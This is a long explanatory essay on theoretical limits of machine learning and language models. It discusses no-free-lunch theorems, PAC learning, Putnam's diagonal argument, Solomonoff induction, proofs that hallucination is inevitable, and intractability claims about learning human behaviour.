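The program that prints one random number also shows a problem with the definition of scope. It does almost nothing, yet it has a scope of thousands of bits, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a set's shortest description, not how much the set contains. A line or two of code can describe a very large set, such as "all strings of up to a million characters," which includes every question of that length anyone could type into a chatbot. The 80,000 random numbers in one of Seto and colleagues' phonebooks take more than four million bits to specify. By Floridi's measure, a system that only looks up those numbers has far more scope than a chatbot that accepts and produces any text of up to a million characters.

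Narrowing a system's range can even increase its scope as measured by description length. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and a short program can list them all. A random half of them typically takes over 1,000 bits to describe, because the program has to specify which strings are included. Floridi may have meant only the meaningful texts, and that set needs a long description. But much of the length comes from the set's irregular boundary, so description length is still a poor measure of breadth.

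Part of the intuition holds even without the formula. Programmers can prove that a sorting program is correct for every list of numbers, however long, because one short rule defines the right answer for all of them. Nobody can give a similar proof that a network will recognise every pedestrian, partly because nobody can write down exactly which images contain one. Certainty depends much less on the number of cases than on whether a short rule covers their differences and whether anyone can specify the right answer.

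Floridi recommends building systems that combine verified and learned components. A self-driving car might pair a verified braking controller with a neural network that interprets the camera images. The guarantee would cover how the controller responds to the information it gets, but the network could still miss a pedestrian.

A verified part helps more when it can check the final answer. If a network proposes proofs and a reliable Lean checker rejects the faulty ones, the system never delivers an invalid proof of a statement written in Lean, in any branch of mathematics. Sometimes it delivers nothing, which Floridi's definition would count as an error if a correct proof exists, but for most purposes this is much better than delivering a wrong answer.

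Systems without a perfect checker can also decline to answer. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the 80 questions it finds easy and 60% of the 20 it finds hard. If it answers all 100, it is right about 91% of the time. If it can tell which questions are hard and declines them, it is right 99% of the time on the 80 that remain. Declining trades breadth for reliability, which is why Floridi suggests that evaluators report coverage and confidence together. How much breadth a model must give up depends on the model, though. A better model that is right on 99% of all 100 questions reaches the same reliability without declining any.

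## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

A model can answer 99% of the questions people have tried and still fail on the next one. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that nothing in logic connects observed cases with unobserved ones. The sun has risen every day so far, but there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't rise tomorrow. Experience also seems unable to justify induction, the step from observed to unobserved cases. The only evidence that nature is uniform is that it has been uniform so far, and using that evidence to predict the future assumes that the future will resemble the past.

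In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that "the future will resemble the past" gives no prediction until someone chooses a pattern. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The first new emerald dug up in 2050 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because it starts from "green" and "blue". A person who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green".

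### What Wolpert proved

David Wolpert turned this kind of doubt into a theorem about machine learning in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain a simple version. Take n possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label. A function f gives a label to every input, so there are 2ⁿ functions. A learner A sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. Let err(A, f) be the share of unseen inputs that A gets wrong when f is the true function. Then for every learner,

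$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{f}\mathrm{err}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

Averaged over all functions, every learner is wrong half the time on inputs it hasn't seen.

Suppose that mushrooms are either red or brown and either spotted or plain, and that a learner has to predict which of these four kinds are poisonous. There are sixteen possible functions that label each kind as poisonous or not. After the learner has seen the labels for three kinds, two functions still fit what it has seen.

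| Mushroom | Poisonous? | First remaining function | Second remaining function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, spotted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red, plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown, spotted | No | No | No |
| Brown, plain | Not yet seen | Yes | No |

Most people would guess that only the red ones are poisonous and predict "no" for the last kind. That is right for the second function and wrong for the first, and predicting "yes" would reverse the result. Any other three labels also fit exactly two functions, which differ only on the fourth input, so the sixteen functions form eight pairs. A learner is given the same three labels for both functions in a pair, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right for exactly one. Every method is therefore right for eight of the sixteen functions.

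More data doesn't change this. If there are 1,024 inputs and the learner has seen the labels for 1,000 of them, about 16.8 million yes-or-no functions still fit those labels, and exactly half of them label any given unseen input "yes". In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use the same kind of counting to prove that, in general, with k possible labels, any prediction for an unseen input is right for one in k of the remaining functions.

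Suppose one scientist tries several learning methods on data held back from training and uses the one that did best, while another uses the one that did worst. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that, before any evidence about the world, there is no basis for preferring the first scientist's hypothesis to the second's.

### What the uniform average assumes

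The theorem gives every function equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin decided each label. The seen labels would then carry no information about the unseen ones, so no learner of any size, and no person, could beat chance. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner that had seen a million 1s in a row would have to give even odds on whether the next digit was a 1 or a 0.

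Coin tosses also hardly ever produce a pattern, so almost all the functions in the average can be learned only by memorizing them.

Wolpert accepted that some methods work better in practice, and he didn't claim that all functions are equally likely in the real world. But he argued that the uniform average has a special status because, among all the possible ways to weight the functions, as many favour one learner as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument counts all weightings equally, and so repeats for weightings the assumption it was meant to justify for functions. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning situations at all. I think they are right that anyone who calls all learners equivalent has to defend the equal weights.

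A formula in Wolpert's 2020 article is more informative than the average. In this formula, a learner's performance depends on how well the probability of each function matches how well the learner does on that function. If the second mushroom function is nine times as likely as the first, a learner that predicts "no" will be right 90% of the time.

A textbook version of the theorem concerns single tasks rather than averages across tasks. For every learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, although some other learner makes no errors on it. The theorem therefore limits each learner separately, because the hard task can differ from one learner to the next. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that this version also depends on how evenly the inputs are spread. If a thousand equally common inputs make up nearly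 everything a learner sees, it needs only enough examples to cover those, even if billions of others are possible. In that case, the theorem holds only in a weaker form that depends on how spread out the inputs are.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems apply to learners that take in nothing but data. Many standard methods also require a model, by which they mean a set of candidate rules or a list of prior probabilities that the user supplies. One such method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples. If there are |F| candidates and n examples drawn independently from one distribution, then on average

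$$\text{error of the chosen rule}\;\le\;\text{error of the best candidate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|}{2n}}$$

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.026, so the chosen rule's expected error is at most 2.6 percentage points above the best candidate's. A method that picks the candidate with the most errors gets an expected error close to the worst candidate's. So whichever candidates the user supplies, there is a good reason to prefer picking the one with the fewest errors.

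This justifies the method but not the choice of candidates that make up the model. On that choice, Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume had confused two claims. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor who predicts the course of an infection assumes something about that infection, which other evidence can support. That evidence rests on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the chain leads back to Hume's problem.

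The guarantee is also less useful for neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit parameters can take 2 to the power of 16 million forms. With ten million training examples, the last term in the formula is 0.74, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. Such networks often do well on new examples anyway, so their success must have some explanation other than a short list of candidates.

### Probably approximately correct learning

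Leslie Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, from 1984, shows how much data a learner needs if the right rule is among its candidates. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε and an acceptable probability δ that the training examples turn out to be misleading. If H is the set of candidates, the number of examples needed is at most

$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

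For a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to 369 examples. A candidate with an error rate above 5% has less than a 95% chance of fitting any one example, so its chance of fitting all 369 is below 0.95 to the power 369, or about six in a billion. Even if all million candidates were this bad, the chance that any of them would fit every example is below 0.6%. So with a probability of at least 99%, every candidate that fits all the examples is right at least 95% of the time on new ones. Going from a million candidates to a trillion only raises the number of examples to 645.

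*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) states that an infinite set of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The set of all functions on infinitely many inputs has no such maximum, so PAC theory supports Wolpert's conclusion that learning requires ruling out some functions or at least preferring some to others.

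PAC theory also doesn't show which small set of candidate rules to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where results outside that range wrap around like the hours on a clock. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious rule is that x goes to x, so 0 goes to 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits the data, and it sends 0 to 9. Each rule belongs to a set of only 361 candidates that leaves out the other. The second set looks contrived, much as "grue" does, but the theory doesn't exclude it.

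The other assumption is that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a learner has seen thousands of observations of planets and predicts their positions well. The PAC guarantee covers more observations of the same kind, but it gives no reason to trust the learner's predictions about a spacecraft, the tides or a planet around another star. Newton's theory of gravity applies to all of these because it explains why planets move as they do. Much of what people want from science is explanations that apply to new kinds of cases, and PAC learning leaves this out. This gap in the guarantee doesn't prove that learned models can't find such explanations.

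### Compressible data and simple functions

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the theorems have little to do with real learning because real data are highly structured. In their test, an ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data. If the reviews were random, the probability of compressing them to 393 megabytes would have more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. The difference was proportionally smaller for recorded speech, which compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled.

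They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, each bit a model saves in describing them adds about one bit to the description of the model itself. A large enough network can memorize random labels, but doing so doesn't help it predict new ones.

Structure in the data only helps a learner that favours the same kind of structure. To test whether neural networks do, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into small images, with one pixel for each feature, and trained a network designed for photographs on them. The network predicted the labels well even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The researchers could explain most of its success by how far they could compress the trained network.

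In another test, the probability GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially as the length of the formula that generated it increased. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did. Because GPT-3 had learned from human text, which is full of patterns, the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. They measured the complexity of a sequence of 100 binary digits by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

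| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

The untrained models favour simple sequences. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference is certainly not due to chance, but it is tiny. Nearly all the preference for repetition in this test came from training, so the test is weak evidence that the architecture supplies the bias by itself.

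People often cite the theorems to show that an expert has to choose a suitable learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one and penalized reliance on the larger one. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are fairly small collections of photographs, and ImageNet is a large one.

| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
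| Swin-B (larger) | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The combination came within half a point of the better network on every collection, without anyone choosing between the two networks. With a different large network, it fell about three points short on CIFAR-100. All the collections contain photographs, so the result is stronger evidence that one learner can handle different amounts of data than that it can handle different subjects.

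### Whether past success can justify a bias

Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask what makes a function simple, since the length of its shortest description depends on the language. They also deny that past success can be the ultimate justification for a bias. Suppose a learner has seen three complete tasks like the mushroom one, each with one of the sixteen functions. If all sequences of tasks are equally likely, the fourth task is still equally likely to have any of the sixteen. Learning how to learn is itself a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it too.

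Evolution faces the same difficulty. If every possible function controlled equally many creatures in a population, and creatures died when their function gave a wrong answer, half of those that survived three yes-or-no tests would still fail a fourth. Selection works only if some functions are more common than others to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think nature provides this bias, because simple physical processes produce simple functions more often. Their account of the right bias builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that favours short programs.

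Goldblum and colleagues haven't solved Hume's problem of induction, but a compression test can still show that the data people actually have are far from random. That makes the theorems' uniform average over all possible problems a poor guide to present-day models. Anyone who rejects this evidence because the future might be different also has no reason to expect that models will keep failing at the tasks they fail at now.

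### What follows for general intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly uses the theorems to argue that learning can be general only relative to a distribution of tasks. The paper also argues that a learner that does well on some tasks must do badly on others, and that fixing a distribution means giving up any claim to universality. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorems to support specialization.

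But a learner can do well on useful functions while losing very little accuracy on the rest. Suppose it gets every unseen label right for a million functions that have some useful pattern, out of the roughly 10^308 functions on 1,024 inputs. Its average accuracy on all the others must then fall below 50% to keep the overall average at one half, but by less than one part in 10^300. Nearly all of those other functions have no pattern, so a learner can give up strict universality without giving up any task that a person would want done. A preference for simple functions is also much broader than a specialization in chess or proteins, because simple functions turn up in almost every subject.

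*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) applies the theorem to language models. It treats hallucination, or producing false statements, as a failure to generalize, and argues that a learner can't tell during training which way of continuing a text is better. If the uniform average described text, a model would do no better on new text than a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens, but Chinchilla's loss corresponds to a choice among about seven. Language models do make false statements, but the theorem can't explain how often, since it gives the same average for every learner.

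The same counting applies to people. Someone who predicts the fourth mushroom from the other three is right for one of the two remaining functions, just as a network is. People usually do better because they already know something about mushrooms, and a network that has read about mushrooms usually does better for the same reason. If the theorems ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would also rule it out in humans.

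The theorems show that every learner needs an inductive bias that doesn't come from its data. They don't limit how well a learner can do in a world with structure, and they don't identify any task that larger models must fail. An argument for such a limit has to examine the tasks themselves. Zhao does this by looking at the feedback a task provides, and argues that models have improved so steadily at writing code because a computer can check it in detail. By contrast, Zhao argues, scaling can't help when different hypotheses produce identical observations.

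## Proofs that every computable learner fails somewhere

The no-free-lunch theorems cover every possible function, and most functions have no pattern to learn. A harder question is whether one learner could master everything that does have a pattern. Computability gives "pattern" an exact meaning. An infinite sequence of 0s and 1s has a pattern if it is computable, which means some program can print it symbol by symbol, forever. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no program can learn to predict all such sequences.

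Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam argued that if there were one correct formula, a computer that had it and all the observations would predict as well as the best possible scientist with the best possible theories, which he could not believe.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reduces the argument to two requirements. A universal predictor has to catch on to every computable sequence, so that after some point it always gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. It also has to be computable itself. For any predictor that meets the second requirement, this recipe writes a sequence on which it fails the first:

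1. Run the predictor on the symbols written so far to get its probability for a 1.
2. If that probability is above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Return to step 1.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor. Its probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of symbols so far plus two.

| Step | Symbols so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol written |
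|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |

The sequence goes on alternating forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but Laplace's rule uses only the counts of past symbols, so it never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. Its loss is therefore at least 0.69 at every step, which is no better than predicting a fair coin toss.

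The recipe is a program made of the predictor plus a few extra lines. Each step finishes because the predictor always finishes. The sequence is therefore computable, so a universal predictor would have to learn it. The same recipe works on a neural network of any size, including one that keeps training on the symbols as they arrive.

Another predictor, which keeps separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, can easily learn the alternating sequence. For this predictor, the recipe produces a different sequence, which settles into repeating 1, 1, 0, 0. A predictor that looks at the last two symbols learns that sequence but fails on a loop of eight symbols. Each further symbol of memory doubles the length of the loop, so a predictor that remembers ten symbols fails on a loop of 2,048.

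One of Putnam's examples was a law about the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, which he held that existing scientific methods could establish if it were true. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and said he would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. A single computable predictor can learn every exact law of Carnap's kind, so their dispute was partly about how general a learner has to be.

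Putnam also thought scientists could avoid this failure by using the first proposed theory that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true theory, they will end up with it. Sterkenburg replies that this puts scientists in the same position as Carnap's formula, because the method works only for theories that someone proposes. If a program proposes the theories, the program and the method together form a computable predictor, and some sequence defeats that predictor too.

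### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a method that does learn every computable sequence. It takes a weighted average of all the computable ways of assigning probabilities to sequences. After each symbol, every member of the mixture gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave that symbol. If member i starts with weight wᵢ and gives the whole sequence x the probability μᵢ(x), the mixture's probability ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x), because the other members can only add to it. Taking logarithms gives

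$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 \mu_i(x)-\log_2 w_i$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss in bits, and the first term on the right is the member's. If a member starts with a weight of one in a million, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that member over a sequence of any length.

Putnam's argument implies that no computer can run this method. Each member must keep giving probabilities forever, and no program can tell in general which programs will do so and which will get stuck. A later version, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, also includes the programs that get stuck. A computer can then approximate the probability of any finite string with estimates that only rise. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and that ratio can rise or fall as the estimates improve.

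Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction* that no computer can approximate the method's predictions from below. The proof adapts Putnam's recipe. If a computer could do so, it could write 1s until its estimate of the probability of another 1 rose above one half, then write a 0 and start again. The estimate would always pass one half eventually, because the method learns every computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the method would give every 0 in it a probability below one half and so would never learn it, which is a contradiction.

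Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard", and researchers approximate it by limiting the length and running time of the programs. The loss bound still holds for a finite mixture, so an equally weighted average of a million predictors never does much worse than the best of them. But these approximations are computable, so they are not universal. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of reference machine. Solomonoff's method therefore gives developers little guidance beyond including many hypotheses, and choosing which ones to favour is itself an inductive bias.

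### How complex a good predictor has to be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that for any number n, some computable predictor learns every sequence simple enough to have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits. He allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

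There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits. Some print symbols forever and the others get stuck. The predictor needs only the number that print forever, not which ones they are. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have printed one symbol more than the data contains, then picks one whose output matches the data so far and predicts the extra symbol it printed. Once the data is long enough, only the programs that print forever get that far.

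Such a predictor can't be much simpler than the sequences it has to cover. Putnam's recipe adds only a few lines to a predictor, so the sequence it writes is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. A 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence of roughly 500 bits and so can't cover everything up to 1,000. If pₙ is the simplest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most n, then

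$$n-c\;\le\;K(p_n)\;\le\;n+2\log_2(n+1)+c'$$

where c and c′ are constants that don't depend on n. For n = 1,000, the simplest predictor has about 1,000 to 1,020 bits, give or take the constants.

This is a clear case of a per-model limit. Every predictor fails on some computable sequence, but another predictor can succeed on that sequence by having its program built in. A larger predictor can always cover more sequences. However, Legg's larger predictors are not larger neural networks of one design, and his theorem doesn't show that training would find them. The theorem also doesn't tightly limit today's networks, since a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold 16 trillion bits.

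The need for a complex predictor also applies only to learning *all* sequences up to some complexity. A rule that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and then has only 0s, even though the sequence is far more complex than the rule.

Legg also found that the sequences only complex predictors can learn are very slow to compute. A single simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. For the hundredth symbol, that limit is about 10^30 steps, so this predictor can learn any sequence that people could compute in practice. But it runs every short program for a very long time, and after 100 symbols it may need about 10^60 steps to predict the next, so it can't be used in practice.

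A further theorem limits what people can prove about general predictors. In a given consistent system of axioms, no proof can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n once n exceeds some value, which Legg puts at around 1,000. If there were such a proof, a short program could search for it and print the predictor it described. The predictor would then be simple, which contradicts the lower bound on its complexity. A predictor would work equally well without the proof, but Legg concludes that developing very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

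### Whether language models must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies diagonal arguments to language models. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function f. It defines a model as hallucinating with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, the model gets at least one of the infinitely many questions wrong.

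Suppose a program can list all the models of some kind, such as those whose running time grows no faster than a power of the question's length. Xu and colleagues say that this class includes every existing language model. Choose the function f, which gives the correct answers, so that its answer to the nth question differs from the nth model's. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. This is called a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, f differs from every entry on the diagonal. In a stronger version, f's answer to the nth question differs from the answers of all the first n models, so each model is wrong infinitely often.

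The function f defeats every model on the list, but f is computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. The proof therefore doesn't establish a limit common to all computable models. No program can list all computable models that always answer, and for this full set Xu and colleagues prove only that each model has some function that defeats it, which can differ from model to model.

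The functions that a model must get wrong also need not resemble anything that people ask about. For a pocket calculator, the theorem gives a function whose value for some sum differs from the calculator's answer. The calculator "hallucinates" with respect to that function, even though it adds correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that real language models must hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. That follows if "general" means able to compute every computable function, but no calculator, chatbot or person has to do that.

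They exempt models that get outside knowledge about f, for instance from a database. A model with a fixed set of tools is still a computable system, so it still has some defeating function, but the tools can give it the right answers for the function its users care about.

A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the inevitability proofs can't explain the practical problems of language models. A simple calculation supports this. The probabilities of all possible questions add up to 1, so some finite set of questions makes up 99.9999% of what users ask. A model that is right about those and wrong about everything else makes infinitely many errors, but a user meets one only once in a million questions. The finite set may be enormous,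 though, and training may not teach the model all the answers. The calculation also assumes that people keep asking the same kinds of questions.

### Five limits claimed for large models

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) argues that five problems limit what scaling can achieve: hallucination, poor use of long contexts, weak reasoning, fragile document retrieval, and poor coordination between text and images. Its arguments for some of these are much stronger than for others.

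For hallucination, they begin with the same diagonal theorem as Xu and colleagues, but their proof that every model is wrong infinitely often contains a slip that isn't in Xu and colleagues' proof. It matches question k with model number k mod (k+1), the remainder when k is divided by k+1. That remainder is always k, so each model is matched with only one question designed to make it fail.

Their theorem about the halting problem does establish a limit that all computable models share. The problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. If a model always answered and was wrong about only finitely many cases, adding a table of corrections would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. So every computable model that always answers is wrong about infinitely many cases, whatever its size or design. This doesn't make any particular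 case impossible, since every program either stops or doesn't, and a model can often work out which.

Another of their theorems concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birth dates of obscure people. According to the theorem, learning m random yes-or-no facts takes a number of examples at least proportional to m/ε², where ε is the acceptable error rate. That can't be right if the examples are accurate, because a learner that has seen every fact once can store them all and make no errors. For 1,000 equally common facts, about 11,500 random examples give a 99% chance of having seen every one. Still, nobody can deduce a random fact from other random facts, so a model that has never received a particular fact faces a set-up limit, which a search tool can remove.

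The results about long contexts depend on how engineers build and train the model. One result assumes that distant words rarely matter in the training data, and another assumes a particular way of encoding positions. A third concerns attention, the weights that a network gives to earlier tokens. If the score of the one relevant token stays fixed while the number of irrelevant tokens grows, its share of the attention falls towards zero. The score only has to grow logarithmically to prevent this, although Mohsin and colleagues call the increase steep. If every irrelevant token scores 0, the relevant one needs a score of 6.9 to get half the attention among a thousand tokens and 13.8 among a million. Mohsin and colleagues list remedies for each problem, including training on longer texts and attending only to selected tokens, so these are limits of particular designs.

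Mohsin and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next token rewards likely text rather than valid inference. They cite tests in which accuracy fell sharply as logical formulas became more deeply nested. These tests are evidence about certain models and one training objective, and developers can also train models on whether their answers are correct. The Lean-checked proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 are evidence against a low limit on reasoning. Mohsin and colleagues attribute fragile retrieval partly to limits on how much text a model can take in, and poor use of images partly to the dominance of language in training. Engineers can change both the text limits and the mix of training data.

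### Declining to answer

The halting theorem applies only to a model that always answers yes or no. A program could run another program for an hour, then output "it stops" if that program has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't. It would never be wrong, and a longer time limit would let it identify more programs that stop.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system with a calculator and a database of correct answers could answer the questions they cover and decline the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but say that any model that answers some unseen question will be wrong for some choice of f, the function that defines the correct answers. For a calculator doing addition, that f is some function other than addition, so their result doesn't show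 that the calculator will add incorrectly.

Kalai and his co-authors partly blame the way people grade models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. An earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala gives a minimum rate of hallucination for models whose probabilities are well calibrated, even with perfect training data. Unlike the diagonal proofs, this result addresses how often errors occur, but it is a set-up limit because it depends on training the model for predictive accuracy.

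### Devices that predict their own universe

David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, found limits that don't depend on computability. In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), he considers any physical device that someone can set up with a question about the universe to get a yes-or-no answer. The device is part of the universe, so some questions are about the device itself.

Suppose a device answers questions with a green light for yes and a red light for no, and the question is whether its light will be red. If the light is green, the device has predicted red, and if the light is red, it has predicted that the light won't be red, so it is wrong either way. More computing power doesn't help, and neither would a machine that could solve the halting problem.

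A similar problem arises when two devices predict each other. Someone asks the first whether the second will answer yes, and asks the second whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong. Two devices that people can set up independently therefore can't both predict each other reliably. One may still be able to predict the other, and a third device can often predict both. So the limit depends on which device is answering, and it doesn't affect most questions about the rest of the world.

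### Whether the proofs apply to people

A person who has to answer yes or no to "Will your answer be no?" is in the same position as the device with the lights. Putnam's argument also applies to people if brains are computable, because a program that simulated a person could always write the symbol that the person considered no more likely than the other. In practice, anyone with a copy of a language model can run such a program against it, but nobody can copy a brain.

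The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem to argue that brains are not computable. If a system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then some true statement cannot be proved in it. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so no such system captures the human mind. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and nobody could simply see that a system as complicated as a brain was consistent. A machine can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true.

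Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. *Incompleteness for Stably Sound Turing Machines* (2020) formulates it as the claim that an idealized mind can't be computable, always right and able to decide every Diophantine problem (whether a given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions) all at once. The idealized mind is either a brain that never deteriorates or the scientific community as it develops. Real people make mistakes and leave many equations unsolved, so the claim doesn't rule out that they are computable.

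If Lucas and Penrose were right that human thought is not computable, the diagonal proofs might apply to learned models and not to people. Otherwise, the proofs give no reason to think human learning is more general, since the same method can construct a task that a human learner fails.

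## Limits set by the cost of computation and by chaos

A task can be computable and still require more computation than anyone could supply. Legg's simple predictor, for example, is far too slow to use. The diagonal proofs don't account for this limit. Real learners have to finish with limited computation, and they often have to start from measurements that are slightly wrong.

### Costs that outrun any budget

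Suppose a machine searches for a program that fits some data by testing every possible program, 10^18 per second. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs.

| Length of program | Number of programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 10^18 | 1 second |
| 80 bits | 10^24 | 14 days |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 10^36 | 42 billion years |

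If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each added bit of input, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more bits in the same time. If the time grew with the cube of the input's length instead, 120 bits would take eight times as long as 60. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

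Training a neural network avoids this search by changing the parameters a little at a time instead of trying every setting. To argue that no method can solve a problem quickly, theorists usually show that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting classes into a timetable. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, though nobody has proved it.

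### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone can feasibly find it.

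They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every machine learning method, including those not yet invented. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than some limit, such that

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

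B is the set of all behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s, and n is the maximum length of a situation's description. If people might do 5 of 100 possible things, a random choice is acceptable 5% of the time, and A only has to beat that rate by a margin ε. The margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than this.

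This standard is very low, so a proof that nobody can feasibly meet it would be a strong result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will almost certainly be a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind.

The proof relies on an older problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Someone receives bit strings with yes-or-no labels and must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Theorists already knew that this problem was intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked for every D, she could run it on the examples and test the result on new ones. A score above chance would point to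 the first case, and a score at chance to the second. She can't have such a method, because it would let her solve an intractable problem quickly.

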